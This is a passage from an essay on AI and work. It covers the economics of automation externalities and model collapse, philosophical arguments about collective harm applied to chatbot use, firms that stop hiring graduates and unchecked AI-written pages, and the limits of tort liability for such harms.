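The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax an activity by the cost it imposes on others, so that whoever decides takes that cost into account. Each firm in the example already bears 0.07 of the 0.35 in lost spending, so a Pigouvian tax of 0.28 per automated task charges the firm for the rest. The firm then automates 0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07, or 35%, which is the joint optimum.

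The firms would still resist the tax unless they got some of the money back. Each would pay 0.28 on 35 tasks, or 9.8 wages, and would end up 3.7 below its profit before AI. Each would need a refund of about 5.9 to be as well off as without the tax, which would leave 3.9 per firm for the people who lost their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending such revenue on retraining, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending, and the tax can then be lowered.

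They reject several better-known remedies because these don't change a firm's choice about whether to automate the next task. A universal basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises spending by the same amount however much firms automate. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so it doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable.

Giving workers a share of profits helps, since some of the money returns as spending. But even if the five firms gave away all their profits, the gap would fall only from 28 percentage points to 23. A firm also wouldn't share its profits voluntarily, because it would bear the full cost and get back only a small part of it in extra sales.

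The firms could also agree to automate less. If four of the five did, those four would automate 42% of their tasks, which is much closer to the optimum. But each would gain by breaking the agreement, and the others could not easily check how many tasks it had automated.

Retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, narrow the gap by replacing lost income. They would close it if they replaced all of that income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore go too far when they write that only a tax on automation can solve the problem. Even in their model, a subsidy would also work. If the government paid firms 0.28 for every job they kept, this would change their decision about whether to automate the next task exactly as much as the tax does, but taxpayers would pay instead of the firms.

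### What a critic would attack

The result depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers find comparable work. If new jobs replaced 90% of lost income instead of 30%, *l* would be 0.05 and the gap would shrink from 28 points to 4. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if re-employment keeps pace with automation. They present the trap as a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that it is already causing a crisis.

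The model also assumes that every automated task removes one worker. According to SIEPR, employment at firms that adopted AI tools for businesses grew by 10% over the next two years, and the firms that spent the most on them accounted for the increase. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this does not show that AI creates jobs. But if each automated task usually removed one worker, we would not see this growth.

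A less obvious weakness is that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only profits and wages when they calculate the waste, which leaves out customers outside the sector who gain from lower prices. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, and the price adjusts until everything sells, so the goods become cheaper when displaced workers spend less. Suppose that people outside the sector spend 0.6 of a wage on its product for every job in it. The price then falls from 1.10 to 0.88 when the firms automate 63%, so anyone whose income has not changed pays a fifth less. Workers as a group still lose, because their income falls by 44%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede, when they extend the model to more productive AI, that their measure understates consumers' gains.

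The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to stories of this kind, particularly a widely read scenario in which AI causes an economic collapse in 2028. Albrecht argues that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who spend part of it and save the rest, and that these savings pay for investment such as data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that such spending only narrows the gap. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the gap in the example would again be 23 points.

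That reply works for a single sector, but spending that leaves one sector may move to another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model of the whole economy to show a larger problem, since layoffs in each sector would reduce sales in all the others. This would be true if total spending fell, but if the money only moved between sectors, some firms would gain what others lost.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, do model the whole economy, and they find the same externality. In their simulation, automation raises what the economy could produce by 10%. But if the central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was, output falls by about 7%, because income moves from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save much of it. If the central bank acts to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. To do this, the central bank may have to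 accept higher inflation for a while, and it may be unable to cut interest rates far enough before they reach zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They say they are not predicting a slump.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas finds that automation would shrink an economy only under extreme conditions. In one calculation, output falls by nearly half, but only after labour's share of income drops from 60% to 5% while the rich already have almost everything they want. People have generally kept finding new things to want, and governments would probably step in long before that point. Imas still thinks weak demand could slow growth.

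The trap is therefore possible, and competition alone would not get firms out of it, but nobody has shown that it is happening. A competent central bank could prevent much of the damage to demand, though it could not decide who gets the income.

### An AI tool that gets worse with use

Shared information may face a similar problem. When developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, the new models can become less accurate and less varied, because unusual material drops out with each round. Researchers call this model collapse. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, modeled what happens when people rely on a tool that deteriorates this way.

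People in the model work in pairs, perhaps on a report, and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part by hand, give it to AI or do nothing. In one set of values from the paper, doing a part by hand takes effort valued at 2 and gives both partners a benefit of 2.25. If both do so, each gets 4.5, or 2.5 after subtracting their effort. Working leaves a person slightly better off even if their partner does nothing, so without AI everybody works.

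Using AI costs only 1.5. While few people use it, its output is as good as human work, so the first person to switch gets 4.5 − 1.5, or 3, and others copy them. But the tool gets worse as more people use it. Once half the population has switched, AI work brings each partner only 1.75. The switching stops there because a person gains 0.25 after costs from their own contribution whether they use AI or work by hand. Everyone, including people who never used AI, now gets 2.25 on average, 10% less than before AI arrived.

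One person who goes back to working by hand gains nothing, because their partners' work is still worse than it used to be. The best average, 2.53, would come from one person in eight using AI. A little use is therefore better than none, and the problem in this example is too much use.

Baumann and colleagues prove more generally that AI lowers average welfare when people would do a task without it and the tool deteriorates enough that some of them still work by hand after it arrives. This holds whatever the exact rate of decline. They think poetry, journalism and scientific research could be tasks of this kind. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, such as transcribing meetings, AI makes people better off even if it deteriorates. But people who get used to AI for transcripts may start using it for research as well.

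The theorem depends on its assumption about how fast quality deteriorates. If the tool in the example lost quality at a fifth of the assumed rate, everyone would switch to AI and each would get 2.6, which is more than before. The model doesn't estimate the true rate. It also makes quality depend directly on how many people are using AI at the moment, but a lab can filter its training data or keep selling an old model if the new one is worse, though the old one does become outdated. Models have kept improving while machine-made text has spread across the web, though they might have improved faster with cleaner data. Baumann and colleagues suggest detecting and labelling AI text so that developers can keep it out of training. If that works, people could use AI as much as they like without making it worse.

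### Is losing work to a cheaper method a wrong?

Suppose AI has cost some graduates their first jobs. Has anyone wronged them, or have they only suffered a loss? The usual defence of the firms distinguishes two kinds of externality. If smoke from a factory dirties a laundry's sheets, the laundry has to use more soap and labour to wash them again, which benefits nobody. If a rival laundry opens next door and charges less, the old one may lose just as much money, but customers gain from the lower prices. Economists call the smoke a real externality and the competition a pecuniary externality, meaning a loss that reaches people through prices.

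The defence then runs as follows:

1. A firm that replaces workers with a cheaper method harms them only through the market, by reducing demand for their labour.
2. Other people's gains, such as cheaper goods, match the losses that people suffer through the market.
3. Nobody has a right that others keep buying their labour.
4. A loss wrongs nobody if others' gains match it and it violates no one's rights.

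If all four premises are true, the graduates have been unlucky, but they have no complaint against anybody.

The first premise is right about the core of the case. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favour taxing AI but agree that replacing labour "is not itself an externality", though they argue that its wider effects can be. If many people lose their jobs, governments collect less payroll tax and pay out more in benefits, while the firms keep the savings. Illustrators and writers have a different complaint. Developers trained models on their work without paying them, and those models now compete with them. Because this complaint is about how developers obtained the work, it would stand even if no illustrator had lost a commission. The accounting graduates can't make it because they had not yet produced anything for a model to learn from.

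### Who gains from the lower prices

The second premise is often true in money terms. If software replaces a trainee who would have earned $40,000 and lets a firm charge a thousand clients $40 less each, the clients' total savings equal the lost salary. But the savings may matter much less to the clients than the job would have mattered to the trainee, who loses a year's income and the start of a career. Most clients would hardly notice $40.

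Lower prices can also help the people who lost the work, as long as they find other work. Imas gives the example of an island where people live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the fishers move to the coconut groves, and cheap fish may leave them better off than before. If machines then take over the groves as well, the workers have no wages and cannot buy food, however cheap it is.

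Economists have another reason to doubt that the gains and losses always match. The standard argument that price effects cause no waste assumes that people can insure against bad luck and borrow against future earnings, but an accounting student, for example, cannot buy insurance against a fall in demand for accountants. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Beraja and Zorzi, who show that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through the change. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, makes the general point that price effects can be wasteful where insurance or credit markets are missing, but does not test whether this is true of AI. In the two scenarios Bayraktar compares, automation lowers total consumption when few people own the machines and workers struggle to retrain, and raises it when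 ownership is broad and productivity gains are large. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two.

So the second premise doesn't always hold. That gives governments a reason to act, because a well-designed policy could leave some people better off and nobody worse off. But it doesn't follow that the accounting firm wronged anyone, because inefficiency is a fault in an arrangement, and people can take part in one without mistreating each other.

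### Speed and scale

The third premise is hard to reject. If graduates had a right to be hired, bakers would have a right to their customers' continued business. Telephone operators had no right to keep their jobs when companies installed automatic exchanges, although Imas notes that many of them did badly afterwards.

But the telephone operators lost one kind of job while most others remained. Faivre and Cen point out that AI may reduce the value of the same skills in many occupations at once, so that someone who loses a job in one of them has fewer other jobs to move to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" camp that expects demand for labour to collapse across large parts of the economy within a few years. The effects on jobs measured so far are much smaller than that.

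Albrecht doubts that people would run out of work even then, because of comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care. In the time AI needs to do an hour's worth of human care, it could do ten hours' worth of human coding. A person who spends an hour on care gives up only one hour of human coding. More therefore gets done if people provide the care and AI does the coding, although AI is better at both. This is a good reason to expect that there will be some work for people. It doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. It also leaves open how a 23-year-old with an accounting degree would pay to retrain as a nurse.

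Speed matters for a similar reason. If accounting lost its junior posts over thirty years, most of the adjustment could come from students choosing other courses and older staff retiring. If it lost them in three, people would already have paid for their degrees. The accounting firm makes the same choice in both cases, and it would be odd if buying the same software were wrong only because the decline was fast. But speed changes how much help the graduates need and how soon, so a fast decline makes a stronger case for retraining, wage insurance and perhaps a tax that slows the job losses.

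### The rules behind the competition

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a contest is fair only if its rules are fair. People can reasonably accept the risk of losing their work to competitors if they also benefit from competition and a loss will not ruin them. Someone who bears the risk without that benefit and protection has a complaint even if every firm followed the rules.

Faivre and Cen describe how payroll taxes favour machines by falling on human labour and not on AI. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $50,000 a year, including $4,000 in payroll tax, and software that does the same work costs $48,000. The firm saves $2,000 by choosing the software. Without the tax, the trainee would have cost $46,000 and got the job, so the software is cheaper only because of how the government raises money. Governments need revenue, and taxing labour may have seemed harmless when machines could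 do less of the work, but it becomes harder to justify as AI improves.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, regards the panic about AI as a distraction from the excessive power of employers. Its proposals go beyond taxes to better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions and lower unemployment. If that diagnosis is right, workers would have a complaint about the rules even without AI. AI would still make those rules matter more, because a weak safety net does more harm when more people need it.

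The Layoff Trap gives workers a further ground for complaint, because in its model the last 28 points of automation lower both wages and profits. Defenders of competition can usually tell the losers that their loss brought some benefit, such as cheaper accounts, but here the only people who gain are customers whose incomes do not depend on the sector. A government could use a tax to stop the firms at the joint optimum. If the real economy ever resembled the model, workers could fairly ask why their government had not prevented a loss that even their employers would have paid to avoid.

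None of this means the accounting firm wronged the two graduates by making its purchase. The firm broke no promise to them and took nothing that was theirs. They have a better complaint against whoever could make the rules fairer and does not. That certainly includes governments, but it is harder to say whether it also includes the firms and everyone else who benefits from the rules.

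## Whether one more use makes a moral difference

The accounting firm has a simpler defence that does not mention markets at all. Thousands of firms have stopped hiring beginners, the partners could say, and young accountants would be in the same trouble if this firm had carried on hiring. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can say the same about the climate, and someone who publishes a page it wrote can say the same about the web. The reasoning goes like this:

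1. The harm will be just as bad whether or not I do this.
2. If the harm will be just as bad either way, it gives me no reason to refrain.
3. So the harm gives me no reason to refrain.

If everyone who contributes can argue this way, the harm gives nobody a reason to stop, even though together they could prevent it. Philosophers call this the problem of collective harm. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the reasoning the inefficacy argument and points out that it rules out only reasons connected with the outcome. A driver might still have reason to leave the car at home to save money or get some exercise. But Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, argues that such reasons do not solve the problem, because they have nothing to do with the damage cars do. A solution has to show that the harm itself gives each person a reason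 to act in the way that would prevent it if enough people did the same.

### The torturers and the Sunday drive

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the best-known example in 1984. A thousand torturers each turn a dial up one notch, which raises the current running through a victim. No single notch changes how the victim feels, but after a thousand notches the victim is in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that the pain would have been just as bad without their turn. Nearly everyone still thinks they all acted wrongly.

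People disagree much more about driving a large, inefficient car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) examined a range of moral principles and concluded that none obliges individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. He still accepts that staying at home would be morally better, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel ashamed. He thinks the driver's real obligation is to get governments to act, and that someone can campaign against such cars while still driving one.

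If the inference is sound, it excuses the torturers as well as the driver. Anyone who wants to condemn the torturers has to find the mistake in it, and then check whether the inference fails for the same reason in the cases of the driver and the chatbot user.

### A small chance of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) rejects the claim that the harm will be just as bad whether or not one person contributes. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many people will buy chicken that day has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group whose size is an exact multiple of 25, in which case not buying would have spared 25 chickens. On average, then, a purchase affects one chicken. This is true for any crate size, because a bigger crate lowers the chance and raises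 the harm in proportion.

The same method works for a web page. Suppose someone has a chatbot write a page about treating sick rabbits and publishes it unchecked. Suppose every 10,000 such pages push one good guide off the first page of search results, and 2,000 readers then each spend an extra 15 minutes looking for advice. Readers lose 500 hours each time the threshold is crossed. If the author has no idea how near the next threshold is, the chance that this page crosses it is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is 500/10,000 of an hour, or three minutes.

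Three minutes is also the average harm per page. Expected harm and average harm are the same for someone who knows nothing about where the thresholds lie. So under Kagan's argument, contributing to a collective harm can be justified if the benefit is large enough. He concludes that buying the chicken is wrong because he assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it. The rabbit page is easily worth three minutes of other people's time if it is accurate and helps twenty owners, but it may not be if it exists only to carry advertisements.

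The calculation also depends on what the person knows and how the system responds. Kagan accepts that a customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chicken can buy the 67th without affecting any order. Walsh (2023), in *Collective Impact*, drawing on Nefsky, objects that a producer facing lower demand may cut its prices or find new customers instead of raising fewer chickens. In the same way, if the search engine filtered out nine in ten unchecked pages before they could affect its rankings, the expected harm from the rabbit page would drop to 18 seconds. Walsh's point is a good objection to assuming that the chance and the harm always balance, but it doesn't refute the method. Walsh also objects that the chance of making a difference is negligible when farms deal in millions of birds. This objection is weaker, because the possible effect is larger too.

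The torturers are harder for Kagan because the example has no obvious threshold. Kagan argues that a case with no threshold is impossible. If we asked the victim "Are you in pain?" after every notch, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end, so it would have to change somewhere. At least one notch therefore feels different from the one before, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it.

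A critic can reply that the victim's answers may waver near the borderline, so a change of answer need not mark a change of feeling. An argument like the one being criticized would also prove that a single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. Nefsky doubts that anyone can rule out cases in which one act makes no difference. The variety of the web may be such a case, since no reader would notice if one more page in a billion resembled the others.

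### Belonging to the group that does the harm

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This leaves open which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose turn of the dial changed nothing can say that it was not part of what hurt the victim. Parfit proposed further principles to decide which acts belong, but later admitted that they left out the acts they were meant to include.

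Kagan also rejects the apparently simpler approach of dividing the harm equally among the contributors, using another of Parfit's examples. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If they share the credit equally, each has saved five. The fifth person could then justify staying with the group instead of going to save someone else, even though 26 people would have been saved instead of 25 if the fifth had gone.

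Christopher Kutz, whose account Nefsky discusses, holds that people take part in a collective act when they intend to do their part in a shared project, and that they are then answerable for what the project leads to. For example, if you spread our picnic blanket over a flower bed while I fetch the drinks, I owe the gardener some kind of apology even though I did nothing wrong. This account fits gangs and companies, but Kutz recognises that drivers have no shared project. Neither do chatbot users, or accounting firms that each decide separately not to hire.

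Users could still join a project to prevent the harm, and perhaps that gives them a reason to hold back. Nefsky replies that telling people that holding back is their part in the project doesn't answer their question about what use it would be. An act that does nothing for a project is hardly a part of it. If holding back counts as taking part because it expresses support, then wearing a T-shirt with a slogan would count equally.

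For Wieland and van Oeveren, it is enough that an act adds to the quantity that does the harm or good, such as carbon in the air, whatever the person intends. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, tests this idea with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys only three bars. The quarter would add to the quantity of money, yet it seems absurd that the third passer-by morally ought to put it in.

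### Doing a fair share

Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness. If a group ought to prevent some harm and most of its members are making the effort, anyone who doesn't is leaving the work to the others. This explains why people resent neighbours who water their lawns during a drought. Jonathan Glover found the idea unconvincing in cases like elections, because "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote".

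Nefsky thinks the fairness argument has a deeper problem. Suppose eight people need to push a car uphill, and one of them has the muscles of a two-year-old. That person's pushing would neither move the car faster nor make the work easier for anyone else, so it can hardly be a fair share of the work. Fairness might require that person to do something else, such as steer. The argument also has little force before anyone has started contributing, as Cullity admits, because someone who refuses to contribute then is not taking advantage of anybody.

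### Helping without making the difference

If these replies all assume that a single act can help, they need to explain how. Nefsky offers an explanation by rejecting the second premise, that an act is pointless as a way of preventing a harm if it makes no difference to that harm. In another of Parfit's examples, ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will take it to ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man less than a drop more, too little for him to feel. But whether the men get relief still depends on how many people pour. A pint can therefore be part of what relieves them, even if the relief would have been the same without it.

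An act can help bring about an outcome only if that outcome is still open. In a variation of the case, a machine will fill the cart whatever anybody does, so pouring in a pint is useless. Nefsky's account can explain why, unlike an account based on membership or expression alone. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that people already think this way about voting. Someone who votes for Clinton may feel that the vote brings victory closer without believing that it will decide the election.

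Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they cannot make a difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. The basic worry is that if the men will be exactly as thirsty with or without my pint, it is unclear why I should care that it was part of what relieved them. One answer is that something can contribute to an effect without being necessary for it, as each of the five thousand firms did when together they caused the college to close its accounting course.

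That seems right about causes, but it doesn't settle how much people should give up. Giving a pint of water might help, and so might giving a week's ration. To choose between them, people need some idea of how much good each pint does on average, so they again need a calculation much like Kagan's.

### Organise first, and hold back in the meantime

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, starts from the rules that people could reasonably accept, given that some of them will break any rule. Kahn calls a bad outcome of many people's uncoordinated acts an "essentially aggregative harm" if it is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm that each act does on its own. The category covers most diffuse harms, and also harms that need several different kinds of act, as when landlords, employers and zoning boards together leave single mothers at risk of homelessness.

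A rule against every act that sometimes adds up to harm would be far too strict. It would forbid better-off people from moving into any working-class neighbourhood, because enough such moves drive out the existing residents. Kahn prefers a rule, based on Nefsky's account, that people should hold back when the harm is a real prospect, acts like theirs would help to cause it, and enough restraint could still prevent it.

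Parfit's approach would require fewer people to hold back than Kahn's rule. Suppose 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. The smallest group that could have prevented the deaths is the 20 who released A, so for Parfit only they acted wrongly. Kahn's rule applies to all 90. It is fairer, because the other 70 did the same thing as the 20, and more reliable, because Parfit's version fails as soon as one of the 20 ignores it.

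Even so, Kahn regards restraint as a stopgap. People who hold back on their own can't be confident that others will do the same. A government can decide who has to do what, enforce it, share out the burden and make exceptions, such as letting disabled people drive where a city has banned petrol cars. So the main duty of individuals is to help create or reform an institution that can prevent the harm. They might join a party, petition a minister or found a campaign, adjusting what they do as others respond. Unlike Iris Marion Young, who describes a responsibility that people share, Kahn gives each person a separate duty to take such steps. The duty to hold back applies when serious harm is close and organising would take too long, and it ends once an institution is preventing the harm.

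But one more name on a petition seems no more likely to change anything than one drive fewer, so anyone who accepts the inefficacy argument about driving can also apply it to campaigning. Kahn's reasoning does not depend on the effect of a single signature. It rests on whether those at risk could reasonably reject rules under which nobody had to organise, and they surely could. That explains why there should be a rule requiring people to organise, but somebody who asks what their own signature will achieve still needs an answer like Kagan's or Nefsky's. Campaigning does have the practical advantage that, if it succeeds, it binds people who would never have held back voluntarily.

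### Does only the collective have a duty?

Walsh denies that individuals have a moral obligation either way. Moral arguments will never persuade enough drivers or shoppers, so Walsh thinks the obligation belongs to governments, regulators and other collective bodies, and to the companies that profit from the harm. Individuals may well have to change their habits, but they would do so because a government has given them an incentive, not because keeping those habits would otherwise be wrong.

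Appeals to conscience rarely change enough behaviour, but people can still have a duty that few of them will fulfil. Kahn also points out that overfishing and climate change developed under working governments, and that some harms cross borders, so no single government has authority over them. If governments are failing to act, somebody has to press them to. On Walsh's view, no one in particular has a duty to do this, whereas on Sinnott-Armstrong's, the Sunday driver at least has a duty to campaign.

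Elizabeth Cripps takes a position between these, holding that people who emit more than they need to are collectively responsible for the harm even though they are not organised, and that each person's duty is mainly to promote collective action. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, accepts the collective responsibility but thinks each emitter's first duty is to emit less. Placani imagines ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap, who discover that their combined weight is tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. They should clearly let go, and Placani argues that the same would be true of a billion passengers.

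The example is persuasive partly because the passengers lose so little by letting go. But if one of them could reach the emergency brake only by holding on to the strap, that passenger should hold on and pull the brake. Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare evidence for an inquiry into the energy use of data centres is in a similar position, and a duty simply to stop contributing would wrongly require them to stop using it.

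### A query, an unfilled post and ten thousand articles

In *Against Vibes Part 2* (March 2026), Bowman argued that a chatbot's electricity use does not oblige individuals to avoid it, because the power may come from renewable sources and one person's use does not affect whether a company builds another data centre. Bowman also believes that any act that causes harm is wrong, however small the harm, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that a query does no harm at all. That claim is hard to defend. Companies build data centres in large units in response to demand, much as the butcher orders crates, so a query has a tiny chance of affecting a decision to build. If a gas plant supplies the power, the query also adds a little carbon to the air. Bowman later conceded that usage figures might help attract investment, which is another possible effect.

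These effects are still very small. If a short query causes a tenth of a gram of carbon dioxide and the Sunday drive causes ten kilograms, the drive does as much damage as 100,000 queries. Almost any use for the answer will outweigh the harm of one query. Kahn's rule of restraint would count the query as a contribution, but people could reasonably reject a version of the rule that applied to a tenth of a gram. So Bowman's conclusion seems right for an ordinary query, though the better reason for it is that the harm is tiny. The same reasoning would not excuse a company that ran thousands of AI agents day and night for no useful purpose.

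Bowman similarly argues that one person's use of a model probably puts nobody out of work. That is plausible for an accountant who asks a chatbot about a tax rule, but not for the partners who decide not to fill a post. Their decision removes an opening, and some graduate probably goes without a first job as a result, though nobody can tell which one. The partners' choice affects how bad the harm is, so the inefficacy argument fails here at its first step.

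The partners did not wrong the graduates by choosing a cheaper method, for the reasons in the previous section, but they may still have had good reason to fill the post. A consequentialist such as Kagan would ask whether the graduate they would have hired loses more than the firm and its clients gain, which could easily be so. Fairness is a further reason to fill the post if the firm expects to recruit experienced accountants whom other firms have trained. Nefsky's objection about the useless car-pusher does not apply here, because a firm that trains one accountant adds one accountant to the supply. If hardly any firms are still training beginners, Cullity's argument no longer holds, and the firm would do better to press its professional body for a scheme that shares the cost.

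Now suppose a publisher has a model write 10,000 articles about sick rabbits and posts them all unchecked to earn money from advertisements. On the earlier figures, each article wastes an expected three minutes of readers' time, the same as the single page. Together, however, the articles are certain to push one good guide off the first page of results and waste 500 hours of readers' time, so the publisher's decision makes a noticeable difference by itself. The benefits do not grow in the same way, because a rabbit owner who has read one such article gains little from another 9,999. Bowman's view of poor output fits this case well. The model has no agency, so whoever chooses to publish the articles causes the harm. The publisher could avoid most of that harm at a modest cost by checking the articles or by publishing ten good ones instead.

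### When one colleague bears the cost

Careless AI text can also end up with a single reader. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) describes workslop as AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task requires. De Fine Licht cites a survey of American desk workers by Liebscher and colleagues, in which 52.5% admitted passing on AI output that they themselves thought careless, poor or unhelpful, and 37.6% had received such work in the previous month. The recipients estimated that they lost 3.3 hours a month to it and said that it came from 2.2 colleagues on average, or roughly an hour and a half a month per sender.

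Workslop is common, but each instance harms a particular colleague rather than causing a diffuse harm. That colleague loses the time and usually knows whose report it was, so the sender can't claim that the time would have been lost anyway. De Fine Licht considers a worker who saves thirty minutes by sending unchecked output that takes a colleague an hour to repair. On de Fine Licht's view, the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to gain a benefit of the same size, so the saving would not justify the colleague's loss even if the two amounts were equal.

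On this account, sending workslop is wrong when it substantially burdens others in a way that the sender could reasonably have avoided and that would not have happened anyway. It can be permissible if the harm is minor, if overwork leaves no realistic alternative, or if a team has agreed to exchange rough drafts. In rare cases it may be required, when a rough draft is the least harmful way to prevent something much worse and puts no outsider at serious risk.

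The recipient of a bad report may know who sent it but not whom to blame. Someone who doesn't know the subject can work honestly for an hour and produce the same hollow text as someone who made no effort. Managers set the deadlines, assign the tasks and sometimes insist that staff use AI. De Fine Licht therefore expects more of the responsibility to fall on managers, and recommends trying lighter workloads and better training before punishing anyone, except where the stakes are high or someone repeatedly and deliberately passes the work on.

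## Blame-based liability and where it stops working

Suppose one of the two graduates finds out that the accounting firm cancelled a post and wants compensation. The graduate would usually sue. Iris Marion Young called the thinking behind lawsuits the liability model, which assigns responsibility by tracing a harm to the particular agents who caused it, usually through fault. She thought it a poor fit for harms that many people produce while following accepted rules. A lawsuit is a good test of her view because a claimant has to prove each part of the case separately.

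A liability claim normally succeeds only if the law protects the interest that was harmed, the defendant breached a duty or supplied a defective product, that breach or defect caused the harm, and the claimant suffered damage that a court can measure in money.

### The graduate and the rabbit owner in court

The graduate's claim is weak from the start because courts protect people's bodies, property and reputations much more readily than their income. Lawyers call financial loss that does not follow from injury to someone's body or property "pure economic loss", and claimants can recover it only in special circumstances. Anti-discrimination law would help if the firm had rejected the graduate because of race or sex, but nobody has a legal interest in a vacancy continuing to exist.

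The second step is no easier. The firm withdrew the post before anyone had signed a contract, and it had no duty to applicants to keep hiring. The graduate could sue the lab instead, but a product is normally defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this software matched invoices as its makers had promised.

Causation is a problem even if the graduate sues only this firm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided, and if 60 people would have applied for the two posts, each had about a 3% chance of getting one. One exception is *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), in which an English court awarded £100 to a woman who had missed the last round of a competition with 50 finalists and 12 prizes, but the organiser had broken a contract with her.

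Only the last step, calculating the loss, is easy. If the graduate earns $30,000 a year in a shop and would have earned $40,000 at the firm, the loss is $10,000 a year.

Now suppose a reader follows the wrong dose given on the unchecked page about sick rabbits, and their rabbit dies. The owner has a protected interest, because a rabbit is property, and can show damage with a vet's bill. A vet might also be able to prove that the dose killed the animal.

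This claim is most likely to fail on breach of duty. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts. The rabbit owner would have a better chance against a company that sold its chatbot as a veterinary service, because it would have invited customers to rely on its answers.

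The rabbit owner gets this far because one page misled one reader. Most people affected by information pollution are more like the readers in the previous section who each spend an extra 15 minutes looking for a good guide. They have lost nothing the law protects, and they could not say whose pages pushed the guide down the search results.

### What liability does well

When a harm can be traced to someone, liability makes the person who ought to pay compensate the victim. It also gives people a reason to prevent harm in the first place. Suppose it costs a publisher $20 to check a page, and an unchecked page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 injury that the publisher would have to pay for. The expected cost of not checking is $50, so checking is cheaper. But the publisher has no such incentive to prevent the average bad page, which wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, because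 no reader will sue over that.

A judgment is also a public statement that somebody did wrong. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a case against Meta and Google over design features of Instagram and YouTube, such as beauty filters and features that keep people using the apps. The jury awarded damages and found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". A tax on social media could have raised the same money, but the claimant would not have received a finding that the companies had wronged her.

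These are good reasons to keep liability wherever it works. They also explain why courts have sometimes relaxed its requirements when victims clearly suffered and the only difficulty was that there were many possible culprits.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

The best-known relaxation comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a 1980 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug using the same formula. By the time the daughters fell ill, many could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

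Under the ordinary rules, every daughter in that position would have lost. The court instead allowed a claimant to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove it had not made the pills in question.

This gives roughly the right total. Suppose 1,000 women each suffered $100,000 of damage and one company had sold 20% of the pills. The company would pay each woman $20,000, or $20 million in total. If the records had survived, it would have owed the full $100,000 to about 200 women, which also comes to $20 million.

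A market-share rule would not help the graduate, who knows which firm cancelled the post and could probably discover which lab's model the firm uses. The women in *Sindell* had suffered a physical injury and accused the companies of failing to test the drug and warn about it, so they lacked only the manufacturer's name. The graduate's claim fails because it involves no legally protected interest and no wrongful act.

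The rule also works only if the products are equally dangerous. New York's highest court refused in 2001 to apply it to handgun makers, partly because guns are not identical and the companies marketed them in different ways. AI models differ at least as much, and customers use the same model for very different purposes.

### Harm to the public as a whole

Governments can also sue for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares, such as the use of a road or river. The government does not have to show which defendant injured which citizen, but it does have to connect each defendant to the nuisance.

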